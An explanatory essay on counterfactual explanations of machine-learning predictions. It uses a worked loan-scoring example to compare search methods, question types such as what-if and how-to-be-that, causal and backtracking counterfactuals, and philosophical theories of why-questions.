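# Counterfactual explanations: a type of question or a type of explanation?

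## What a counterfactual explanation says and how one is found

A counterfactual explanation describes how the input to a predictive model would have to differ for the model to give another, specified prediction. The standard example is a refused loan. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) described a lender that turns down an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have offered the loan at £45,000. The explanation compares the actual case with a similar hypothetical one and gives the model's output for both, without describing the model's inner workings.

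*From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to 2014 work by David Martens and Foster Provost on a classifier that labelled websites as adult content. They explained a site's label with a list of words whose removal would have changed it. Wachter and colleagues extended the approach to tabular data, which consists of rows of numbers and categories, such as a bank's customer records, and gave a general method for computing the explanations.

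### A loan model small enough to work by hand

A predictive model is a function that takes a list of facts about a case and returns an output. The facts are its features and the output is its prediction. Suppose a lender uses three features: I, yearly income in units of 10,000 euros; Y, years in the current job; and D, the number of missed payments on record. The lender computes a score

z = 2I + Y − 3D − 5

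and approves the loan if z is at least 0. One applicant earns 30,000 euros, has spent two years in the job and has missed two payments, so I = 3, Y = 2 and D = 2. The score is 6 + 2 − 6 − 5 = −3, and the lender refuses.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the prediction switches from one outcome to the other. Here it is the plane z = 0 in the three-dimensional space of income, years in the job and missed payments. The applicant is three points short of it. An income of 45,000 euros (I = 4.5) would make up the difference, and so would five years in the job (Y = 5) or one missed payment instead of two (D = 1). Each of these is a correct counterfactual explanation of the refusal, and so are endless combinations of smaller changes. For example, an income of 37,500 euros with three and a half years in the job also brings the score to exactly 0.

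*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, distinguishes three things that the word "explanation" can cover. The explanandum is the thing that needs explaining, here the refusal. The explanation, in the paper's strict usage, is the process that yields some insight into the explanandum, typically an algorithm. The explanans is the information that this process produces and the person receives.

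That information can take several formats. A feature attribution scores each feature by how much it contributed to the prediction; for this applicant, one could list the terms of the sum, +6 for income, +2 for years in the job and −6 for missed payments. A heatmap does the same for an image, using colour to mark the regions that counted most. A rule gives conditions under which the prediction holds; for example, this lender refuses everyone who earns at most 30,000 euros, has at most two years in the job and has missed at least two payments. An example is another case, real or invented, for comparison, such as a past applicant with similar figures whom the lender also refused. A text explanation gives the reasons in ordinary sentences.

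### What counts as closest

The boundary contains infinitely many points, so a method needs a criterion for choosing among them. Wachter and colleagues took theirs from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true when B holds in the closest possible world where A does. A good counterfactual explanation should likewise change the input as little as possible. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (Russell, 2019), a follow-up by one of Wachter's co-authors, starts from the wanted prediction and defines the task as finding, among all inputs x′ that receive it, the one at the smallest distance d(x, x′) from the original input x.

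The 2017 paper folds both requirements into a single quantity to minimise:

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output on the changed input, y′ is the desired output, and λ (lambda) is a positive number that sets how much weight missing the desired output gets relative to distance from the original input. The first term, the prediction loss, falls to zero as f(x′) reaches y′, while the second grows as the changed input moves away from the original. The search adjusts the input while holding the model's internal weights fixed, whereas ordinary training adjusts the weights to fit fixed data. Wachter and colleagues found that, in practice, any optimiser capable of training the model seemed to work equally well for finding the counterfactual.

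A great deal then depends on d. Adding up raw differences would make little sense, because one unit of I is 10,000 euros and one unit of Y is a year. Wachter and colleagues divide each difference by the feature's median absolute deviation, or MAD, and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = sum over all features k of |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

The MAD of missed payments is the median distance of past applicants from the median number of missed payments. If five past applicants had missed 0, 1, 1, 2 and 5 payments, the median is 1, the distances from it are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 4, and their median is 1. If the 5 were a 50, the MAD would still be 1, but the standard deviation would rise sharply. A feature that varies a lot from person to person has a large MAD, so a change in it counts for less.

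Suppose the lender's records give a MAD of 1 for income, 2 for years in the job and 1 for missed payments.

| Change | Size | MAD | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from 30,000 to 45,000 euros | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Years in the job from 2 to 5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Missed payments from 2 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The missed payment is closest, even when compared with mixtures of changes. One unit of scaled distance adds 2 points to the score through income, 2 through years in the job and 3 through missed payments, so the shortest way to gain three points is to change only D. Sums of absolute differences tend to concentrate the change in one feature. This is one reason for using them, because an explanation that alters one feature is easier to take in than one that alters all of them. Squared differences spread the change across features. Under a plain squared distance, the nearest point on the boundary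 is roughly I = 3.43, Y = 2.21 and D = 1.36, so all three features change.

Wachter and colleagues found the same contrast on real data. They trained a small neural network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance test score and race, which the dataset records as 0 or 1. They then searched for the changes that would make five students' predicted grades exactly average. With a plain squared distance, the search produced values such as 0.3 for race. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, some of the explanations contained impossible grade averages, −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. With the MAD-scaled distance, the grade averages did not change, and the first student's explanation contained only one change, a test score of 34 instead of 39. For both Black students in the group, the explanation changed both race and test score,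 which is direct evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race.

### The search, step by step

Lecture slides from Politecnico di Torino (2024) lay the procedure out as a short loop:

1. Fix the original input, the wanted output, a tolerance for how far the output may miss, and a low starting value of λ.
2. Pick a random input as the first candidate.
3. Adjust the candidate to make the combined quantity as small as possible.
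4. If the output still misses the target by more than the tolerance, raise λ and adjust again from the current candidate, until the miss is small enough.
5. Start over from new random inputs, and keep either the best candidate or the whole list.

In the loan model, with z as the output and 0 as the target, the effect of λ can be calculated exactly. At λ = 0.05, any change to the applicant adds more to the distance than it takes off the penalty for missing the target, so the best candidate is the applicant unchanged. At λ = 1, the best candidate has D = 1.06 and a score of −0.17. At λ = 10, it has D = 1.006 and a score of −0.017. Income and years in the job stay the same throughout. Once λ exceeds 1/18, the score misses the target by 1/(6λ), which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero.

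As λ grows, the candidate approaches the boundary from the refused side, and the lender would still turn it down at any finite λ. Russell therefore asks for a very tight tolerance, but this needs a large λ, which turns the problem into a deep, narrow valley where optimisers perform poorly. His own method drops λ and requires the candidate to cross the boundary, as a hard constraint.

The search also returned 1.006 missed payments, but the number of missed payments must be whole. For a feature that takes only certain values, Wachter and colleagues run the search once with the feature fixed at each value and keep the closest result. On the loan model, that gives D = 1 and a score of exactly 0. This takes little computation for a single yes-or-no feature but becomes impractical with many. Russell estimated that a credit dataset from the scoring company FICO would require about four million runs.

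The random restarts in the fifth step guard against local minima, which are candidates that no small adjustment improves even though a better one exists elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues suggested that the different minima could also provide different explanations. Russell pointed out that this does not work for linear models, because the combined quantity has only one minimum and every restart ends there. The loan model is linear, so the search always returns the missed payment.

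### When the closest change is one nobody can make

The applicant cannot undo a missed payment. Wachter and colleagues warned that a single counterfactual may rest on a fact that is correct but that the person cannot change. It can still be useful. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and a counterfactual can serve one of these aims but not another. If the lender's file is wrong and the applicant missed only one payment, D = 1 is useful for contesting the decision, since a corrected file would earn the loan, but it is useless as advice for the future.

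One repair is to rule out such changes before the search begins. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) consider only changes that a person could carry out. They mark some features, such as age, as immutable and let others change in only one direction, since a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one. If D may not fall, the loan search returns a change in either income or years in the job, which tie at 1.5. For linear models, their procedure either finds the smallest permitted change that would alter the decision or proves that none exists. The 2017 method does not provide such a proof. If it returns D = 1, the applicant still does not know whether a different change would lead to approval.

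The proof is useful because some people have no route to approval. In a credit card dataset of 30,000 people, Ustun and colleagues found that under certain models, no permitted change would get some people approved. They traced this to a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan. A lender could record only recent defaults instead, so that these people would regain a route to approval as their defaults aged.

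Another repair is to return several counterfactuals and let the person choose. Russell's method finds the closest change, forbids it, and searches again. On the loan model, it returns the missed payment first and can then return income and years in the job in turn. Russell tried the method on the law school data, using a simpler model than the original network. For the first student, whom the model placed above average, the method found three separate ways to fall below: a lower test score, a lower grade average, or being Black. The 2017 search had returned only the test score for that student. The two models differ, so the comparison is not strict, but it shows how a single closest counterfactual can leave out an important dependence.

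Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, look for the whole set at once. Their method, DiCE, minimises

average prediction loss + λ₁ · average distance from the original − λ₂ · diversity

where diversity is the determinant of a table of similarities between the counterfactuals, each similarity being 1/(1 + distance). For a set of two, this works out as 1 minus the square of their similarity. Two copies of the same counterfactual have similarity 1 and diversity 0. The income change and the years-in-the-job change lie at distance 1 from each other on DiCE's scale, which averages over the features where the 2017 formula adds them up, so their similarity is 0.5 and their diversity 0.75. Users can cap the range of a feature or name the features that may change. Mothilal and colleagues also replaced the squared loss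 with one that drops to zero once a candidate is safely past the threshold, since a loan applicant needs an approval and gains nothing from a still higher score.

All of these searches treat the features as independent unless someone adds further constraints, but real features change together. For example, an applicant who stays in the job and gets a raise of 2,500 euros a year will have I = 3.5, Y = 4 and a score of 0 after two years, a year sooner than the counterfactual "five years in the job" suggests. Wachter and colleagues left causal links out on purpose, arguing that an accurate causal model is hard to build and convey, and that a person checking a file for errors does not need one. Their argument is sound for contesting a decision but weaker for planning around it. Mothilal and colleagues apply a causal filter after the search to remove suggestions such as a higher degree at a younger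 age.

The basic task has changed little since 2017. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, report that practitioners still widely use the plain version, which looks for the smallest change that yields the wanted prediction. For smooth models such as neural networks, the popular methods use the gradient to find the direction in which the quantity being minimized falls fastest. Decision trees have no gradient, so the common choice is an evolutionary search, which varies a pool of candidates and keeps the better ones. Both approaches usually find a counterfactual that works, but they don't guarantee that it is the closest one, which is computationally hard to find for most kinds of model.

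*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods for finding counterfactuals on 18 datasets and found none that was best on every measure. The 2017 method still did fairly well. It took under a second, while the slowest took more than 470 seconds, and its counterfactuals stayed close to the original input, though they could fall in regions with little real data.

### Type of question or type of explanation

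Wachter and colleagues presented counterfactuals as a "novel type of explanation" outside the existing classifications, and much of the field has followed them. Domnich's *Advancing Human-Centric Counterfactual Explanations in Explainable AI* (2025) lists them as a separate method alongside feature importance and simplified stand-in models. Amgoud and Cooper's *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) also treats them as a type of explanation, one of two main ones, but distinguishes the two by the question each answers. If Alice asks why she is ineligible, the answer is that she earns $20,000, while if she asks why she is not eligible, the answer is that she would have qualified at $35,000.

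That division doesn't depend on the format of the answer, which varies in practice. Ustun and colleagues present their counterfactuals as a table, and Russell presents his as sentences. So "counterfactual" may name a type of explanation, alongside attributions, rules, heatmaps and examples, or only a type of question that an explanation in any of those formats could answer.

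## Which question a counterfactual explanation answers

The refused applicant might ask the lender, "What if I earned 40,000 euros?" This is a forward what-if question, in which the applicant names a changed input x′ and wants to know the prediction f(x′). The applicant might also ask, "What would it take to get the loan?" This is a how-to-be-that question, in which the applicant names the prediction y′ and wants to know which changed input x′ close to x would give f(x′) = y′.

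The lender can answer the forward question by running the model once. With I = 4, the score is 8 + 2 − 6 − 5 = −1, so the lender would still refuse. Answering the how-to-be-that question requires a search, such as the one that found the missed payment. The usual counterfactual explanations come from such searches, so they answer the how-to-be-that question.

Researchers nevertheless tend to present counterfactual explanations as answers to "what if". Mertes, Karle and colleagues (2022) write in *Alterfactual Explanations The Relevance of Irrelevance for Explaining AI Systems* that these methods try to answer the question "What if...?". Shmueli and colleagues also start from what-if scenarios, but they distinguish counterfactual explanations from causal inference. In causal inference, a researcher fixes the "if", such as taking a drug, and estimates the "then", whereas someone seeking a counterfactual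 explanation starts from the "then" they want and looks for the "if".

Each kind of answer contains part of the other. Suppose the lender replies that 45,000 euros is the smallest income that would get the applicant the loan if the other features stayed the same. The applicant can infer that 40,000 is too little, but can't tell from this reply alone whether 60,000 would be enough. More income always helps with this lender, but a different model might penalise a high income after only two years in a job. If the lender instead replies that the closest change overall is one fewer missed payment, the applicant learns less about income. That change lies at a scaled distance of 1, so the lender would refuse every input closer than that, including an income of 39,000 euros, at distance 0.9. An income of 40,000 lies at exactly 1, so the applicant can't tell whether it would be enough.

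Forward questions can also replace the search, at least when only one feature changes. An applicant who knows that 62,000 euros would be enough can keep halving the gap between the refused and approved incomes. Asking about 46,000, 38,000, 42,000, 44,000 and 45,000 finds the threshold to the nearest 1,000 in five questions. This works because every income above the threshold is also approved. It becomes much harder when several features may change together.

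### When the prediction stays the same

"Still refused at 40,000 euros" is a semifactual, a changed input for which the prediction stays the same. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) contrasts the "even if" of semifactuals with the "if only" of counterfactuals. In its example, Alice takes a taxi to a party and arrives late. The semifactual is that she would have been late even if she had not taken the taxi.

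A person who asks a forward question cannot choose whether the answer will be a semifactual or a counterfactual. At 40,000 euros the answer is a semifactual. At 50,000 the score is 1 and the lender approves, so the answer is a counterfactual. The question is worded the same way in both cases, and only the model's decision boundary determines which kind of answer it gets.

A how-to-still-be-this question is a direct request for semifactuals, because the user wants to know how much could change without changing the prediction. It is most useful to someone who likes the current outcome. For example, an applicant with an income of 50,000 euros, two years in the job and one missed payment has a score of 4 and is approved. Their income could fall to 30,000 euros before the lender refused.

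For the original applicant, the answer to the same question is "any income below 45,000 euros". A single semifactual has to pick one value from that range, and *Even-if Explanations* reports that semifactuals are more convincing when they differ more from the actual case. "Even if you earned 44,000 euros" is indeed more informative than "even if you earned 31,000". But the size of the difference is a poor guide on its own. "Even if you earned nothing" is true but useless to the applicant, although the change is twice as large as the one to 45,000. Mertes and colleagues describe a semifactual as a move towards the decision boundary that stops just before crossing it, which excludes this case.

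They also propose the alterfactual, which changes irrelevant features as much as possible to show that these features do not matter. Their example is a lender telling an applicant that the decision would be the same whatever the applicant's skin colour. Formally, an alterfactual is the input farthest from the original that keeps both the prediction and the distance to the decision boundary. The formula alone also allows changes to relevant features. An income of 60,000 euros with four missed payments also gives a score of −3, although both features matter a great deal to this lender. The definition therefore needs the paper's verbal restriction to irrelevant features.

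In a why-not question, someone asks why the model predicted one outcome and not another, called the foil. The foil is obvious if a lender only approves or refuses, but suppose the lender also offers a smaller loan for scores from −2 up to 0. The applicant would have needed 35,000 euros for the smaller loan and 45,000 for the full one, so "Why did you refuse me?" has two answers until someone specifies the foil.

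| Question | The asker supplies | The answer supplies | In the loan model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward what-if | A changed input | Its prediction | At 40,000 euros, still refused |
| How-to-be-that | A desired prediction | A changed input that gets it | One missed payment, or 45,000 euros |
| How-to-still-be-this | The current prediction | Changes that preserve it | Any income below 45,000 euros |
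| Why-not | A foil | What made the difference | Too many missed payments for this income and time in the job |

### Where the lists of questions come from

These categories come from attempts to list what people want to know about a system. In 2009, Brian Lim and Anind Dey crowdsourced questions about context-aware applications, which adapt to sensor readings such as a user's location or activity. They sorted the questions into "intelligibility types", including inputs, outputs, certainty, why, why not, how and what if.

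In *Why these Explanations?*, Lim, Yang and colleagues (2019) restated the types for machine learning. In their version, a what-if explanation lets users set the input values and see the simulated result, while a how-to explanation tells them which inputs to change to get a different result. They noted that AI researchers had paid little attention to what-if explanations, although people find them intuitive. They also reported that, to learn how a mobile app would behave in a new situation, some users asked the expected what-if question, while others acted out the situation and then asked why.

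In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) worked in the other direction, surveying the available explanation methods and asking which questions each could answer. They started with Lim and Dey's question types and added two, "how to be that" and "how to still be this". The other seven categories were why, why not, what if, how, input, output and performance, and the researchers wrote sample questions for all nine.

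They then took this "question bank" to 20 designers and user-experience practitioners at IBM, who went through the questions on cards and discussed which ones their users had asked or might ask. The team extracted 170 user questions from about 1,000 minutes of recordings. The existing categories covered 124 of them. The team set aside 22 of the other 46 as too specific to one product and sorted the remaining 24 into five new forms, such as questions about how the system will change over time.

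Why and why-not questions came up for every product, but the practitioners mentioned only three what-if and how-to-be questions. This is weak evidence that people do not want such answers. The practitioners were speaking for their users, they all worked at one company, and few commercial products offered the feature at the time. Liao and colleagues had also put "what if", "how to be that" and "how to still be this" on a single card to save time, so the interviews cannot show which of these questions people missed or wanted. An unsatisfying answer to a why question led one practitioner, who worked on a sales tool, to ask a forward what-if question. An attribution had given a product's boot cut as the reason for its poor prospects, and the practitioner complained, "would it be different if it was a skinny cut?"

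The bank is also good evidence that "counterfactual" can describe either a type of question or a type of explanation. Liao and colleagues describe "what if", "how to be that" and "how to still be this" as counterfactual questions. But in their table of methods, counterfactual examples answer "why", "why not" and "how to be that" questions, not "what if" questions. For those, they list other methods, such as plots of how the prediction changes as one feature varies.

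Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2022), in *From Black Boxes to Conversations*, made the division sharper when they built a chatbot to answer questions from the question bank. They listed 73 questions in ten categories and assigned each one a source of information. Fifty needed no explanation method, including every what-if question, which the chatbot can answer by running the model on a new input. They assigned how-to-be-that and why-not questions to a counterfactual method (DiCE for tabular data), and most how-to-still-be-this questions to Anchors, which finds conditions sufficient to keep the prediction the same whatever the values of the other features. They define an explanation method as one that gives some access to the model's reasoning, so under their definition the answer to a forward what-if question is a prediction rather than an explanation.

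Their sample conversation also shows a weakness in using one method for two questions. The model predicts that a 39-year-old state employee earns at most $50,000. When the user asks why it did not predict more, the chatbot replies that the person's age is too low and the type of employer unsuitable. It adds that the model would have predicted more for the same person at 66.3 years old and self-employed. The user then asks about changing only the occupation, and the chatbot replies that a job in tech support would be enough, even though the person would still be 39 and a state employee. So when the chatbot said the person's age was too low, it was presenting one way to get the other prediction as the reason for the original one.

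Shen and Huang (2021), in *Explaining the Road Not Taken*, used the question bank to look for gaps in research. They compared a 43-question version with 218 papers from 2015 to 2020 on explaining language-processing models. Sixteen of the questions concerned what a system did not or could not do, and ten of those were why-not, what-if, how-to-be-that or how-to-still-be-this questions. Only three of the papers focused on counterfactual explanations, though Shen and Huang noted that newer work had already begun to fill the gap.

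Other lists classify questions and explanations differently. In *Natural Language Interaction with Explainable AI Models*, Akula, Todorovic and colleagues (2019) studied a system that recognises actions in videos. They distinguished ten types of question, including three types of what-if question, from six types of explanation. One of the six is "counterfactual explanation", but they use the term in an unusual way. When a user asks what would follow if the person in the video had no head, the system replies by asking whether a person can exist without one. This reply challenges the premise without giving a prediction or a changed input.

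Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) sorts questions into three classes by the reasoning they require, adapted from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's ladder of causal reasoning. "What" questions require associations between events, "how" questions require simulating a change to the situation, and "why" questions require undoing what happened and simulating other causes. Miller puts what-if questions with the "how" questions, one step below counterfactual reasoning, because they are only about what would happen in a different situation.

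Lim and Dey treat a forward what-if question as its own type, Liao and colleagues class it as a counterfactual question, and Miller classes it as a "how" question. The lists disagree partly because they sort questions by different things. Sorting by what the asker supplies is the most useful for judging explanations of a model, because that determines whether the lender has to evaluate the model once or search through its inputs.

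### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

A contrastive explanation explains why one outcome occurred instead of another, called the foil. Mertes and colleagues note that people often conflate it with a counterfactual explanation. Miller distinguishes the foil, which is an alternative outcome, from a counterfactual in the sense used in theories of causation, which is an alternative cause.

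His example of a woman opening a door shows that a true counterfactual can fail to explain why someone did one thing rather than another. Someone asks, "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" and hears, "Because she was hot." This is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either. In both cases, it is true that if Elizabeth had not been hot, she would not have opened the door. But she would not have turned on the air conditioning either, so the counterfactual does not explain why she chose one over the other.

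A contrast can also be between two things that both happened. Miller reports a classification by the philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber that includes contrasts between two objects and between two times. Suppose the applicant asks, "Why did you refuse me and approve my colleague?" Both people and both decisions are real. The colleague earns 50,000 euros, has spent two years in the job and has missed one payment. A contrastive answer lists both differences, the colleague's higher income and cleaner record. The counterfactual answer is shorter and needs only one of them, because the applicant would have got the loan with either the colleague's income or the colleague's record.

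A good answer to a why-not question often contains both reasons and counterfactuals. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) requires both when explaining the decisions of robots that follow a behaviour tree, a branching plan that selects the next action. It defines the answer to "Why A and not B?" as a set of reasons for A and a set of counterfactuals under which B would have happened. Each reason must have at least one counterfactual that contradicts it. For example, the robot ended a task because the user's frustration level was 0.8, and it would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or below. The reason alone would not tell the user how low the level had to be for the robot to repeat the sequence.

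Lim and colleagues make a similar point about format. They regard a why-not explanation as essentially a how-to explanation when it tells the user which values to change. If it instead scores how much each feature counted towards one outcome and against the other, they find it of little use for deciding what to change.

For a system that chooses actions, a why-not question can become a forward question about what a different action would have led to. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) explains the decisions of a self-driving vehicle in traffic, and treats "Why did you not turn right?" as a what-if query about the vehicle's own actions. The system can simulate what would have happened under the foil, turning right. A lender could similarly estimate what would have happened after an approval, for example whether the applicant would have repaid.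 That might justify the refusal, but it would not tell the applicant which facts led to it.

### Changing a number or changing the world

"What if my income were higher?" is ambiguous in another way, regardless of whether the applicant is asking a forward question or a how-to-be-that question. It may mean changing one number in the input and leaving the others alone (the input-level reading), or changing something in the applicant's life and letting the other features adjust (the world-level reading).

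Suppose the applicant's employer will pay no more than 30,000 euros, so the applicant must change jobs to earn 45,000. Years in the job then fall to 0, the score is 9 + 0 − 6 − 5 = −2, and the lender refuses. The new job would have to pay 55,000 euros to bring the score to 0. The job at 45,000 would also bring the score to 0 after two years, provided that the applicant misses no more payments and the lender keeps the same model.

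Wachter and colleagues use both readings. They describe a counterfactual as a statement of how the world would have to be different, but their formal definition covers the case where some variables had changed and "all other variables had remained constant". A few paragraphs later, they suggest calculating changes in income and career together, so that the result is a realistic possible world.

They have a good reason for the input-level definition. They compare the model to a woman who believes a man is trustworthy because he is a Capricorn. The statement "if he were not a Capricorn, she would not trust him" can be true even though star signs have no effect on honesty, because it describes her reasoning. In the same way, the input-level statement "at 45,000 euros, the score would be 0" correctly describes the lender's model, but the applicant would be wrong to read it as a forecast about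 changing jobs.

Elsewhere, people expect the world-level reading. In *WhatIfBench*, a set of tasks introduced in *The Illusion of What If* (2026), a language model must explain what would follow from a counterfactual premise. The answer must stay faithful to the premise, describe the mechanisms in between and follow the consequences through several steps. An answer that changed one fact and held everything else constant, as the 2017 definition prescribes, would fail the task.

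### Pearl's three steps

Pearl's theory of causation gives the standard method for the world-level reading. It requires a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that give each variable's value in terms of its causes. Some of those causes are background conditions that the model does not explain. For the applicant, let S be the income that the current employer pays, T the years since the applicant joined that employer, and M the number of payments missed. The equations are

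I = S

Y = T if I = S, and 0 otherwise

D = M

The middle equation expresses the assumption that a different income means a different employer. To work out what would happen at 45,000 euros, one takes three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the background conditions from what actually happened. Since I = 3, Y = 2 and D = 2, it follows that S = 3, T = 2 and M = 2.
2. Action: replace the equation for income with I = 4.5 and leave the other equations in place.
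3. Prediction: calculate everything else. Income no longer equals S, so Y = 0, while D is still 2. The lender's score is −2.

Abduction makes the answer about this applicant, who would still have two missed payments after moving to the new job. Without abduction, one might look up people who already earn 45,000 euros. If they typically have six years in the job and no missed payments, their score is 10 and the lender approves them easily, but that score reflects their own histories.

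### Recourse through interventions

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera applied these steps to advice for people whom a model has turned down, in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2021). Recourse is a person's ability to obtain a better decision by changing things within their control. Instead of the closest input, Karimi and his co-authors look for the cheapest action:

minimise cost(a), subject to f(x_a) = y′

Here a is an action, such as taking a job at a given salary, and x_a is the full set of features that results from it, computed by abduction, action and prediction. If the only permitted action is changing jobs and the cost is the size of the raise, the answer for the loan applicant is 55,000 euros. Acting on the features that a counterfactual changes produces exactly that counterfactual only if no other features depend on them.

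Causal effects can also make the task easier. In an example from the paper, a bank approves a loan when salary plus five times the account balance reaches $225,000. A customer has a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000. The usual counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of any extra salary, a raise to $85,000 also lifts the balance to $28,000, which brings the total to $225,000. The raise in the usual salary counterfactual is therefore two and a half times as large as necessary.

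The difficulty is knowing the equations. In a 2020 paper on recourse under imperfect causal knowledge, Karimi and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee recourse without the true equations, and they looked instead for actions that succeed with high probability. In the loan example, the applicant gets the loan if the current employer would match an offer of 45,000 euros, because Y then stays at 2. A lender can't tell from its records whether the employer would match the offer.

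### Backtracking

Pearl's action step overrides an equation, so income becomes 4.5 whatever the employer pays. A backtracking counterfactual leaves every equation intact and traces the change back to different background conditions. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers gave a general formal account of backtracking in *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022), citing evidence from psychology that people often reason this way.

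For the applicant, the equation I = S still holds, so an income of 45,000 euros means that the employer had been paying 45,000 all along. Then S = 4.5, Y is still 2, and the score is 0.

| What "if I earned 45,000 euros" means | I | Y | D | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the number in the input changes | 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Approved |
| The applicant takes a new job now | 4.5 | 0 | 2 | −2 | Refused |
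| The employer had always paid that much | 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Approved |

Backtracking gives the same features here as changing the number alone, but it also explains how a person could come to have them. The features would differ if better-paying employers only hired people with a clean record, because tracing the higher income back would then change the missed payments as well. The background can usually be altered in many ways, so the method needs a measure of which alterations are closest to the actual conditions, much as the original search needed a distance between inputs. Backtracking suits a person who wants to know what sort of applicant the lender approves. It does not help the applicant decide what to do next, because they cannot change what the employer paid in the past.

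### What the advice takes for granted

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan examined the gap between features and actions. They identified four assumptions that must hold for such explanations to be useful as advice.

One assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action. "Earn 45,000 euros" could mean asking for a raise, changing employers or taking a second job, and each affects the other features differently. Another assumption is that the data alone can put different features on a common scale. Under the MAD-scaled distance, 15,000 euros more income counted the same as three more years in the job, but the two changes are far from equal for someone about to retire or someone with a job offer.

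The explanations also assume that features matter only to the decision at hand. A better-paid job may mean a longer commute or less time with one's children, but the distance formula includes none of this. The explanations further assume that the model is stable over time, that it has only two outcomes, and that moving further in the recommended direction never hurts. If the applicant takes the job at 45,000 euros and waits two years, the lender may have replaced its model by then.

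A causal model addresses the first of these problems and part of the third, but it requires facts about the applicant that the lender does not have. Barocas and his co-authors see a paradox here. These explanations are supposed to respect people's autonomy by letting them decide how to respond, but to fit the advice to a person's life, the lender must either collect a lot of information about that life or make assumptions about it on the person's behalf.

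## Philosophical accounts that tie explanations to questions

Researchers who list users' questions leave open whether each kind of question needs its own kind of explanation. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1960s, and their theories lead to opposite conclusions about counterfactual explanations.

### Bromberger and the exception to a rule

Bromberger (1992), in *On What We Know We Don't Know*, argued that an account of explanation must consider how questions shape inquiry. His 1966 essay "Why-Questions", reprinted in the book, proposes that a person who asks why has met an exception to a general rule, and that the correct answer names what made the case exceptional. Bromberger called the laws behind such answers abnormic laws, which have the form "no A is B unless C".

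One such law holds for the loan model: the lender approves every applicant who earns 30,000 euros and has spent two years in the job, unless they have missed more than one payment. Under this law, the answer to the applicant is "because you missed two payments". It is also true that the lender approves every applicant with two years in the job and two missed payments, unless they earn less than 45,000 euros. Under this second law, the answer is "because you earn too little". Which answer helps depends on what the applicant took to be normal.

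The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on questions reports an objection by Paul Teller to Bromberger's theory. Someone who asks why a pole is 40 feet high could be told that if a 50-foot wire were stretched from its top to the ground, the wire would touch the ground 30 feet from the base. Teller argued that the theory has to accept this answer because a suitable abnormic law supports it. The answer is a true counterfactual, but it is not an explanation, because the pole's height determines where the wire would land and not the other way round.

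### Van Fraassen's three parts of a why-question

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, identified explanations with answers to why-questions. He opens with a story about a tower that casts a shadow over a terrace. The owner says he built the tower as many feet high as the years since Marie Antoinette's birth, so the height explains the shadow. The housemaid says he chose the height to make the shadow cover the terrace, where he had once declared his love, so the shadow he wanted explains the height. The geometry is the same in both accounts, so geometry alone can't determine which fact explains the other.

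On this theory, a why-question has three parts. The topic P is the true statement the asker wants explained. The contrast class X is a set of statements in which only the topic is true. The relevance relation R specifies what sort of reason the asker wants, such as a cause, a justification or a purpose. An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where A is a true statement that stands in the relation R to the topic and its contrasts.

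Suppose the lender approved loans for two of the applicant's colleagues, Ana and Ben, and approved one for the applicant a year ago. The rows below share the same topic and differ only in the contrast.

| Why did the lender refuse the applicant now... | The contrasting case | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| rather than Ana? | 50,000 euros, two years, two missed payments; score 1 | The applicant earns less |
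| rather than Ben? | 30,000 euros, two years, one missed payment; score 0 | The applicant missed one payment more |
| rather than a year ago? | 30,000 euros, one year, no missed payments; score 2 | The applicant has since missed two payments |

Income fully answers the question in the first row, but it can't answer the one in the second because Ben earns the same as the applicant. The answer also depends on R. If the applicant wants the lender to justify counting missed payments, the answer has to describe how earlier borrowers with such records repaid their loans, and facts about Ana or Ben don't show that.

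Some why-questions have no answer. Van Fraassen's example, as the encyclopedia describes it, is paresis, a disease that only some people with untreated syphilis develop. Who develops it is assumed to be random. If John is the only one of ten untreated syphilis patients to develop paresis, nothing explains why he did and the other nine did not. But his syphilis explains why he developed it when two people who never had syphilis did not.

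David-Hillel Ruben and Dennis Temple thought the contrast unnecessary, since they took "why P rather than Q?" to mean "why P and not Q?". Mark Risjord replied that this makes different questions equivalent. The lender that also offers a smaller loan illustrates his point. A flat refusal rules out both loans, so "refused and not given the smaller loan" is true in exactly the same circumstances as "refused and not given the full loan". If Ruben and Temple were right, the two why-questions should have the same answer, but the answers differ because the two loans required different incomes.

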